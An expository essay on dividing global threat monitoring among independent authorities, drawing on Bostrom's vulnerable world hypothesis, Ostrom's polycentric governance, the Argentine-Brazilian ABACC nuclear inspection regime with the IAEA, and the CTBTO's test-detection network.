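# Global threat monitoring by several independent authorities

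## Why one global monitor is proposed, and what a plural design would change

Global threat monitoring means watching, across borders, for activities that could cause a catastrophe, such as enriching uranium for a bomb, testing a nuclear weapon or building a dangerous virus. For decades, inspectors have visited nuclear plants under treaty, and networks of instruments have monitored for underground explosions. Most of this work is aimed at states, because states have owned the most destructive weapons. A technology cheap and simple enough for a handful of people to misuse would be much harder to monitor, because someone would have to watch laboratories, workshops and perhaps homes in every country.

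One proposal gives global threat monitoring to a single authority that holds the data, the analysis and the power to act for the whole system. A plural design divides these functions among independent authorities, in the hope that each will catch the others' mistakes and abuses. But this design may leave gaps, and the authorities may secretly collude. Whether those weaknesses are worse than the dangers of a single authority depends a good deal on how the work is divided.

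### The vulnerable world argument

The best-known case for near-complete monitoring is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far people have pulled out white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, he imagines a history in which people can make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way, without plutonium or enriched uranium. Any capable science student could soon build one, and a few students would do it.

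The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

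Of the several kinds of vulnerability in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", only Type-1 leads directly to mass surveillance. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual" will very probably wreck civilization with it. Bostrom uses that term for people who would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still count as Type-1. A bomb that levels one city must be very easy to make, because it would take hundreds of separate bombers to bring down a civilization. A germ that kills billions from a single release would count even if, in Bostrom's example, it took five semi-skilled people a year to make.

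Bostrom arrives at watching nearly everyone by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works for highly enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to produce, but not for glass, which is everywhere. Deterrence doesn't stop people who accept their own destruction. Shrinking the apocalyptic residual helps less than one would expect. He suggests that halving it might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how few attackers would be enough. He also finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If they all tried, a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss more than 80.

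The remaining option is interception, for which Bostrom sketches a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck and fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He adds that it would have to exist before it was needed, perhaps on standby, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only hours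 or days ahead.

In Bostrom's scheme, each state watches its own citizens, so there is not yet a single controller. But if one malicious person anywhere can start a pandemic that kills billions, a single state that refuses to install the system, even to protect its citizens' privacy, endangers everyone else. He therefore adds global governance strong enough to compel that state, which puts one authority above the national systems. He notes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower could fill that role.

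In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and says that nobody has shown him a data series with such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries about building policy around very unlikely, extreme cases. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine, and he does not say whether the full system's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

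People fear a single controller mostly because nobody could correct its mistakes or abuses. If one authority holds all the footage, runs the software and commands the police, nobody outside it can show that it arrested the wrong person, missed the right one or turned the cameras on its critics. Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a pernicious ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The Foresight Institute, in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, adds that power on this scale attracts people who want to misuse it, and that well-meaning officials at the top would be open to extortion. Both suggest dividing control among several parties. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which technical and legal limits allow only agreed facts to be released, and several independent parties must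 consent before the system runs. The Foresight Institute wants "multipolar active shields", a set of mutually suspicious monitors that watch one another.

### Five functions that can be central or divided

"Division" is still vague, because monitoring consists of at least five functions: collecting information, holding the data, analysing it, judging whether it shows a violation, and acting on the judgement. The effect of division depends heavily on which of these is divided, as an invented example shows. Three towns share a lake and agree that nobody may dump a certain solvent in it.

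| Function | Central version | Divided version |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | One boat takes all the water samples | Every town takes samples all over the lake |
| Holding data | One archive keeps the results | Every town keeps a full copy |
| Analysing | One laboratory tests all the samples | Three laboratories test each sample |
| Judging | One inspector rules on whether a reading proves dumping | Two of the three towns must agree |
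| Acting | One warden can shut any factory | Each town's warden can shut factories on its own shore |

Suppose all three towns take samples but send them to one laboratory. A factory owner can defeat all three by bribing that laboratory. Now suppose one boat takes the samples and three laboratories test them. If the owner bribes the skipper to avoid the polluted bay, three honest laboratories will agree that the lake is clean. Either system could be called "decentralized", but one bribe could defeat it.

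Dividing a function can also mean different things. If each town samples only its own shore, the lake has three monitors, but each stretch of water has only one, and nobody else is in a position to contradict it. Monitors can contradict each other only if the areas they sample overlap. A joint consent rule, such as the two-of-three vote in the table, has a different effect. It stops one town from shutting a rival's factory on a pretext, but it also lets two towns protect a polluter.

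Suppose each of the three laboratories misses 20 per cent of real spills and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of tests on clean water, and that their errors are independent. If one alarm is enough to shut a factory, the system misses only 0.8 per cent of spills (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but it wrongly shuts a factory in 27 per cent of tests on clean water. If two laboratories must agree, wrongful closures drop to 2.8 per cent and missed spills rise to 10.4 per cent. People worried about Bostrom's black ball will want the first rule, while those who mainly fear the police will want the second. The towns could use both, taking new samples after any one alarm but requiring two alarms before a warden acts.

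The Panopticon can be divided into the same five functions. The tags collect the data, the cloud stores it, the software analyses it, the freedom officer judges and the police act. In a footnote, Bostrom offers a variant in which the software sends an anonymized feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least 10 of them think the matter deserves investigation. This divides power over judging, but not over the other four functions. If somebody instructed the software to ignore a particular person, that person's feed would never reach the 100 citizens.

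Holding data is the function people most easily forget, because an archive seems to do nothing. The Foresight Institute gives the example of Google, whose employees, it says, meant no harm but still let the company gather a dangerous amount of personal information in one place. A foreign state hacked the company, and the American government used national security letters to demand customers' information.

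### Polycentric governance

The literature on how divided authority can produce order began with a debate about American cities. In the mid-twentieth century, a typical metropolitan area had dozens of overlapping governments, including a county, many small cities, and special districts for water or schools. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted one large government for each area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) nicknamed that large government "Gargantua" and defended the existing arrangement. They described it as a polycentric political system, one with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. More generally, polycentric governance is rule by several overlapping centres of decision-making, none of which has final authority over everything.

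The word "formally" matters because the centres may not function independently in practice. The article, which Vincent Ostrom reprinted thirty years later in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), treats this as an empirical question to be settled case by case. The centres form a system only to the extent that they take account of one another when competing, contracting and cooperating, or have some way to settle conflicts.

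The main example is Los Angeles County. When the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, the county expanded its system of producing services for cities under contract, and other new cities signed up. The county sold police protection in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its supporting services, at a stated price. A city could buy from the county, buy some services from a neighbouring city or a private firm, or do the work itself. Under a county contract, the city decided what services residents should get, the county did the work, and a grand jury scrutinized the county's prices and accounts.

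Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors noted limits to the patchwork of local governments and made no general claim that many governments work better than one. Two of the limits matter for global monitoring. First, an authority's boundaries have to contain the thing it is trying to control. Pasadena could do little about its severe smog because the smog formed over the whole basin, so responsibility moved to county districts and then, increasingly, to the state of California. Second, serious conflicts needed someone outside to settle them. When several cities pumped water from the same underground basins, they settled their claims in the state courts. The patchwork therefore depended on courts whose rulings bound everyone in it, and sovereign states seldom accept such courts.

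Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, applied the idea to commons, such as fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, that many people use and anyone could ruin. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, traces her interest to early work on California's water industry, where many public and private producers had to deal with one another. In her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had collapsed, and drew eight design principles from those that lasted. They include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that fit local conditions, and a say for users in changing those rules. Under these principles, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and disputes can be settled quickly and cheaply. Outside governments respect the users' right to organize, and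 large systems are made up of layers of smaller ones.

The remaining principle is that the monitors are either users themselves or accountable to the users. In some irrigation systems, the timetable makes the farmers monitors. They take water in turns, and the next farmer in line waits by the channel. She will notice if her neighbour runs over his time, and he will notice if she starts early. Both lose water if the other cheats, so neither needs to be paid to watch. Where a village does hire a guard, the villagers he watches can dismiss him. The wearers of freedom tags have no such power over the officers who watch them, unless some institution gives it to them.

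This evidence comes mostly from local commons, where people know each other, meet repeatedly and can see a breach themselves. Elinor Ostrom (2010) made a case for extending it to global problems in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*. The conventional theory of collective action predicts that nobody will make a sacrifice for a common good until an external authority sets rules, monitors behaviour and punishes offenders. She replied that field studies and laboratory experiments had found a surprisingly large number of small and medium-sized groups cooperating without one. Scholars had also once presumed that only the largest scale mattered in governing cities, but her group's comparisons of police forces never found a large department that provided direct services to citizens better than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. She suggested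 that the presumption that only a global authority can handle a global problem might be equally mistaken, and that many centres could try different policies, learn from one another and monitor one another. *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* adds that policies adopted only at the global scale are unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and firms.

Elinor Ostrom called global efforts a necessary part of the long-term solution. But the parallel with her work gives limited support to the kind of plural monitor Bostrom's argument would require. Her global case is climate change, where every tonne of avoided emissions helps and a household that insulates its roof also saves money. Bostrom puts such problems in a separate class. He sees no need to stop each individual act in advance, because emissions build up slowly, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards,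 and it does little harm if a few slip through. None of this holds for a Type-1 technology. The Ostroms' work gives good reason to expect that divided authorities can function and keep each other honest, but much less reason to expect that they will miss almost nothing.

### Coverage, independence, collusion and capture

Coverage is the share of relevant places, actors or events that a monitoring system can observe. The boat that avoids one bay has incomplete coverage, as does a treaty that a worrying state has not signed. Bostrom's argument requires coverage close to 100 per cent. High coverage does not ensure honest reporting, since a single controller could in principle observe everything and report none of it.

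Independence is the degree to which one monitor's failure, silence or corruption leaves the others unaffected. Separate names and offices do not guarantee it. Three laboratories that buy the same faulty test kit will make the same mistake on the same day, which is a common-cause failure: one event or dependency that disables several monitors at once. Let *q* be the chance that one laboratory misses a spill on its own, *n* the number of laboratories, and *c* the chance that some shared fault blinds them all. The chance that every laboratory misses the spill is then

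*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

With *q* at 20 per cent, three laboratories and no shared fault, this gives the earlier figure of 0.8 per cent. A shared fault with a 5 per cent chance raises the figure to about 5.8 per cent. Using ten laboratories instead of three lowers it only to about 5 per cent, and no number of laboratories can bring it below that. After the first few monitors, money is better spent on finding out what they have in common than on adding more.

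Collusion is an open or tacit agreement to hide or misuse findings, either between two monitors or between a monitor and somebody it is supposed to watch. If two towns each overlook the other's favourite factory, they are colluding even if nobody mentions it. In the arithmetic above, collusion has the same effect as a shared fault, but people choose it, and they will choose it more often as the reward grows.

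Capture is control of a monitor by a party it should watch, or by one powerful sponsor, through money, staff, equipment or threats. It doesn't require the monitor's agreement. If a single company pays for all three laboratories and can replace their directors, the staff may learn which results cause trouble. A party with good intentions can also capture a monitor. For example, a rich member state that supplies most of the sensors and trained analysts can end up deciding what the other members are able to see.

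For any real system that claims to have several independent monitors, the definitions turn into four questions:

1. Who performs each function? An organization chart with many names on it may still have one laboratory, one archive or one paymaster in the middle.
2. What does the system cover, and which places, actors or events lie outside it?
3. Who can contradict whom? A monitor can contradict another only if it has its own evidence, or access to the same evidence, and somewhere to publish its disagreement.
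4. What happened under pressure? Most arrangements look independent while nothing is at stake. The informative moments are the ones when a powerful member wanted a particular finding, or when an honest report would have cost the monitor its funding or its access.

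## Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1992 through a small joint agency in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that inspects nuclear plants around the world, also sends its own inspectors to these plants.

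These visits are a form of nuclear safeguards, which are checks on whether anyone has taken nuclear material out of peaceful use to make a weapon. Safeguards concentrate on the material because the same equipment can serve peaceful or military purposes. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator keeps running the uranium through them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

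### From secret plants to a joint agency

Argentina and Brazil stayed outside that treaty for decades. The IAEA safeguarded some of their installations under narrower agreements, but both countries also built plants that no outsider could inspect. In 1983 Argentina revealed that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and in 1987 Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium too. Each country had to consider that the other might be working towards a bomb.

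Their rivalry was fairly mild, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a Washington think tank, points out that it never grew into an arms race like the one between India and Pakistan. In a dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy, Costa finds that both governments gave priority to building confidence and integrating their industries in the 1980s. After the return to civilian rule, their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants. In November 1990 Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil signed a joint declaration that renounced nuclear explosives, approved a common system of accounting for nuclear material and committed both countries to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA.

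A bilateral agreement of 18 July 1991 turned the declaration into law and created ABACC. On 13 December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a second treaty, the Quadripartite Agreement, which entered into force on 4 March 1994. It commits both states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors several years before they joined the global NPT, in 1995 and 1998 respectively.

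### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a factory in Brazil makes fuel for power reactors. Its operator records how much uranium arrives, how much leaves and how much is on site. Brazil's nuclear authority sends reports based on these records to ABACC, which keeps central accounts for both countries and sends the IAEA a monthly list of changes. The IAEA also receives a description of the factory, including its layout and the material's route through it, so that inspectors know where to measure.

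ABACC then chooses its inspectors. Each government nominates candidates and ABACC's governing commission appoints them, but only Argentines may inspect the Brazilian factory, and only Brazilians may inspect plants in Argentina. The IAEA picks its own team from inspectors whom both states have accepted. If the states object to someone, the IAEA must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors takes up the matter.

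At the factory, the inspectors audit the books and compare them with what they find. The basic sum covers one "material balance area", a part of a plant where inspectors can measure everything that enters and leaves:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the factory began the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, received 400 and shipped 380, it should have 1,020 left. If the inspectors find 1,017, the missing 3 kilograms could be residue in the pipes, a measurement error or a theft. If the measurements are accurate to within 5 kilograms, the result is consistent with an honest operator. If they are accurate to within 1 kilogram, the operator has to explain the difference. The IAEA therefore has to state how accurate the measurements are along with the amount unaccounted for.

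Inspectors select items at random instead of weighing and analysing every fuel pellet. They check many of these items with portable instruments, without cutting them open, and take samples for laboratories to analyse. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, ABACC and the IAEA take their samples together, from the same randomly selected items. Before leaving, inspectors can seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. Cameras record what happens between visits. If the seals and cameras have both worked without a break, inspectors do not need to measure everything again.

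ABACC sends its inspection reports to the IAEA, but the two organizations draw separate conclusions. The agreement requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings with its own measurements and observations. If the IAEA's Board finds that it cannot rule out diversion of material to weapons, it can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Neither ABACC nor the IAEA has the power to seize the material.

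### The agency and its work

ABACC is small, and its founders gave Argentina and Brazil equal representation. Two Argentines and two Brazilians sit on the commission, which sets guidelines and supervises the work. The secretariat, which runs the inspections, has six members from each country, and the posts of secretary and deputy secretary change hands every year. Eleven administrative staff support them.

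ABACC's inspectors carried out 112 inspections in 2024 and made 61 further visits to verify that plants matched their declared designs, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Seventeen of the inspections were unannounced. The inspections took 543 inspector-days, 387 in Brazil and 156 in Argentina, although Argentina has twice as many facilities. One reason was that a transfer of spent fuel at Brazil's Angra 2 power station required inspectors to be there almost continuously from April to September.

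ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries that year, applied 1,265 seals, and made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments. Its secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. Counts for 2025 on ABACC's website differ only slightly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 75 | 75 |
| Inspections | 112 | 119 |
| Designated inspectors | 100 | 98 |
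| ABACC cameras | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 49 | 45 |
| Significant quantities of nuclear material | 4,655 | 4,780 |

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less concentrated material, one significant quantity is a much larger amount, so the last row does not mean that the two countries hold thousands of bombs' worth of material ready for use.

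### Whether friendly neighbours would report each other

ABACC's inspectors work for the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions instead of employing them full-time. In 2024 it called on 55 of the 100 people on its list. ABACC says that their jobs make them more effective inspectors. This is plausible, since somebody who runs a fuel line at home should recognize odd readings and weak excuses. But an Argentine inspector may want to work with a Brazilian plant's managers one day, and knows that Brazilians will soon be inspecting plants in Argentina, so each side can be lenient with the other without anybody proposing it.

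Like the farmers in Elinor Ostrom's irrigation systems, Argentina has its own reason to watch its neighbour, because a Brazilian bomb would threaten it regardless of relations between the two governments. It has much less reason to object to a late report or a room that inspectors could not enter. Its incentive to overlook irregularities is therefore strongest when they are small, and a secret weapons programme might look like a series of small irregularities for years.

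ABACC's constitution doesn't remove this problem. Each state has two of the four commissioners, so neither can outvote the other, but two commissioners who want to protect their own country can also block a majority. In disputes over the Quadripartite Agreement, at least, the drafters put ABACC on the side of the governments it inspects. ABACC and the two states together choose two arbitrators, the IAEA chooses two, and a fifth serves as chairman.

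The usual reply is that the IAEA provides a third check. It has its own staff and laboratories, and it answers to a board on which Argentina and Brazil are a small minority. If the two governments agreed to overlook something, they would still have to hide it from inspectors who work for neither of them. The IAEA can also ask for additional measurements or samples at its own expense.

This check is less independent than it could be, because all four parties wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. The IAEA takes ABACC's inspections into account when deciding how many of its own to carry out. The two organizations share many cameras and instruments, so one faulty camera can leave both without footage. Joint sampling also makes it more likely that both will overlook missing material. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, a cheat has emptied five of them, and inspectors open 20 at random.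 They have about a 32 per cent chance of opening none of the empty ones. If two teams each chose 20 at random, the chance that both would miss the empty ones would be about 10 per cent. If both test the same 20, it stays at 32 per cent, however good the second laboratory is. Joint sampling does help expose a dishonest or careless laboratory, because two laboratories testing material from the same container should get the same result.

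The same argument arose earlier over the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six countries founded in 1957 and whose inspectors check nuclear material in all its member states. During the NPT negotiations, Euratom's members hoped that its safeguards would be enough. The Soviet Union and others objected that this would be self-inspection, since allies would be vouching for one another. Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed a compromise in 1973 that kept Euratom's inspectors and gave the IAEA the right to verify their findings with its own measurements. The Quadripartite Agreement follows the same pattern.

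In some respects, the objection applies more strongly to ABACC than to Euratom. Euratom's inspectors are permanent officials of the European Commission and come from many countries, so a government that wanted them to overlook something would have to influence an institution it shares with many others. In South America, it might need to influence only one other government. ABACC does have the advantage that the inspector always comes from the country with the most to fear from cheating.

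### Plants that nobody has declared

The checks described so far cover only material and plants that a government has declared. A government that wanted a bomb might leave its declared uranium alone and build a secret plant. In 1991 inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden this way, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that countries may sign. It entitles the IAEA to more information and lets inspectors visit places where a country has declared no nuclear material. There they can, for example, take swabs to check for traces of uranium.

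Argentina and Brazil have both resisted the Additional Protocol. Brazil argues, according to Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich's *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (2012), that the protocol puts more intrusive duties on countries without nuclear weapons while countries that have them fail to disarm. It also objects to the cost and to the burden on its industry. By Costa's account, the two countries rejected the protocol for different reasons. In the 2000s Brazil wanted technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted access to foreign markets, so they could have reached the same position without colluding. For the design of a system with several monitors, the effect is still similar to collusion, because neither country is pressing the other to open undeclared sites to inspection.

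Their refusal became an international issue when the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, tightened its rules on technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Some members wanted to sell this technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil objected, as did South Africa, which had itself signed the protocol (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). A draft of the rules allowed for a regional arrangement such as ABACC. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011) argued that ABACC could "in no way meet the objective" of the protocol and that the group should not treat it as a substitute. In June 2011 the group nevertheless agreed to accept a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board "pending" an Additional Protocol.

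Jonas and colleagues accept most of the criticism but still defend the decision. They point out that the Quadripartite Agreement lets the IAEA inspect undeclared places only through a special inspection in particular circumstances. The IAEA can therefore conclude each year only that *declared* material in Argentina and Brazil has stayed in peaceful use. They say that ABACC does not provide the assurance the rest of the world expects, but they think mutual inspection adds something to ordinary IAEA safeguards. They also think the suppliers could reasonably trust the two countries, which already had enrichment technology and had had no serious problems since the agreement began. Goorevich chaired one of the group's committees, so their defence comes partly from inside the organization that made the decision.

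The two sides are largely answering different questions. Regular visits from expert neighbours are useful for detecting misuse of a known Brazilian enrichment plant, but they help only indirectly with finding a secret one. Argentine engineers may know which Brazilian specialists have changed jobs or which firms have placed odd orders, and that could arouse suspicion long before an inspector in Vienna noticed anything, but the engineers still could not inspect the suspected site. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two countries that excused each other's violations would have one, just as two honest countries would.

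### Hidden centrifuges and submarine fuel

The best-known test of the system came at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, where Brazil was preparing to enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes. IAEA officials who visited the plant complained that walls and coverings hid some of the equipment. Brazil admitted this and said it was protecting its technology from copying. It refused full access, and the two sides did not reach a settlement until November 2004. NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, says questions persisted about the extent and purpose of Brazil's programme.

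The Quadripartite Agreement itself gave Brazil an argument. It lets a state ask inspectors to treat a sensitive stage of a process as a separate material balance area. It also lets the state show them secret design documents on its own premises without handing over copies. Inspectors then treat the hidden stage as a closed box and measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. This can work well if they know about every pipe that enters or leaves the box. If a wall hides some of the piping, they cannot be sure that they do, and even a careful calculation may miss uranium moving through a pipe they don't know about.

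The dispute is also relevant to the claim that neighbours know more. If Argentine inspectors were content with the covered equipment, they may have known enough about Brazil's programme to see that it was harmless, or they may not have wanted to embarrass a partner that would be inspecting Argentina's own enrichment plant. An outsider could not tell which from their silence. This is a fair argument for having a third party, since the IAEA had less reason for tact and its complaint led to a negotiation, although it did not get everything it asked for.

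Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine raises a harder problem because the treaty itself allows a gap in ordinary safeguards. Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, a state may use nuclear material for propulsion, including in submarines, and "special procedures" replace the ordinary ones while it does so. The state must promise not to use the material for weapons during that time, and the IAEA must know the material's total quantity and composition. But the arrangement may not involve classified knowledge of the submarine or require the IAEA to approve the project. Ordinary safeguards resume only when the fuel returns to another nuclear activity. Inspectors would have to accept that some of the material they normally count was at sea, in a reactor they could not examine.

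In a working paper published by the United Nations, Brazil replied that ordinary IAEA agreements contain a similar provision and that its submarine project is entirely home-grown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) warns that a new class of "nuclear submarine states" would blur the line between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. That would matter even if Brazil never misused any nuclear material, because a less trustworthy government could later cite the precedent.

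Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussing the special procedures (IAEA progress report, 2024). Talks between ABACC and the IAEA's secretariat began in late May 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA in Nuclear Submarine Negotiations* (2022). ABACC's formal role is limited. Brazil must notify the IAEA through ABACC, but under Article 13 the arrangement itself is between Brazil and the IAEA, so Argentina has no separate vote on how much Brazil may withhold from inspectors. The Rio Times reported that diplomats in Vienna had told the newspaper *Folha* Brazil would almost certainly have to accept an additional protocol covering the places that handle the submarine's fuel and reactor.

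## The nuclear test monitoring network and its shared data

ABACC's inspectors mostly visit plants that a government has declared. A nuclear test is harder to hide than an undeclared plant, because an underground explosion sends vibrations through rock and across borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, is building a worldwide network to record these vibrations and other traces of nuclear explosions. Each host country runs the stations on its own territory, and every state that has signed the treaty can get the data.

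The treaty dates from 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, however small. By August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). It is still not in force, because 44 specific states must all ratify it first and nine of them have not. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, the CTBTO operates the network provisionally, and states send it data voluntarily.

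When finished, the International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, Alaska Native News reports. The CTBTO had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February 2026, according to its press statement (CTBTO 2026). The network has four kinds of station. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations measure radioactive particles and gases in the air. The first three kinds can show when and where something exploded, but proving that the explosion was nuclear usually requires radioactive traces.

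The network can detect an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Less testing was a choice* by Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty, so a country cannot avoid monitoring by staying outside the treaty. The main limit on the network's coverage is the size of the explosion. Stations often record events well below 500 tonnes, but analysts find it much harder to identify their cause.

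### From a vibration to a judgement

If something explodes underground in western China, some 700 kilometres from the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan, the first vibrations reach the station about a minute and a half later. These are compression waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel. Shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side, arrive more than a minute after them.

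Many seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. A computer can combine their recordings to cancel out some of the random background noise. In theory, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so a station with 16 sensors would be four times as sensitive as a station with one, but the real gain is smaller. The computer can also estimate the direction of the source, because the waves reach some sensors slightly before others.

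The host's staff keep the station running and send its data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna. The CTBTO requires each station to be online at least 98 per cent of the time. A team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, which runs 22 of the network's stations, took 8 tons of equipment to the Antarctic Peninsula to install the latest one.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how software in Vienna detects possible signals by comparing the average shaking over a short period with the average over a longer one. If the ground has moved by 2 units on average over the past minute and by 8 over the past second, the ratio is 4, and software set to respond at 3 would flag a possible signal. The software then looks for signals at different stations that could have come from the same place at the same time, and makes an automatic list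 of events. Analysts check this list, search for events missing from it, and publish the result in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. About 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin start on the automatic list. In the region around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, the bulletin is fairly complete down to about magnitude 4 and less and less complete below that.

Member states receive the recordings as well as the bulletin. Many have national data centres, which can add readings from their own instruments and repeat the analysis with other methods. In the lake example, each town would get a share of every water sample along with the laboratory's report. A mistake by the analysts in Vienna therefore need not mislead a country with good seismologists, though a country without any still depends heavily on those analysts or on a friendly country.

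Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that, under the treaty's protocol, states make the final judgement on whether an event was an earthquake, an ordinary explosion or a nuclear test. The secretariat, the CTBTO's permanent staff in Vienna, supplies data and analysis but cannot find a country guilty. A powerful state therefore gains less by gaining control of the secretariat than it would if the secretariat could issue binding verdicts. But when governments disagree, nobody has the authority to settle the matter.

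### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty, since in 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

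The Americans had a possible motive for exaggerating, because Chinese testing would make an American test easier to justify. In October 2025 President Donald Trump had announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this in his speech just before he accused China.

In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. He also gave the 500-tonne limit and said that the treaty's means of dealing with smaller explosions would be available only after it entered into force. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, quoted the finding but not the limit, and said it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless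 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The finding does not demonstrate this, because the CTBTO would have reached the same finding if a test had been small enough or muffled enough.

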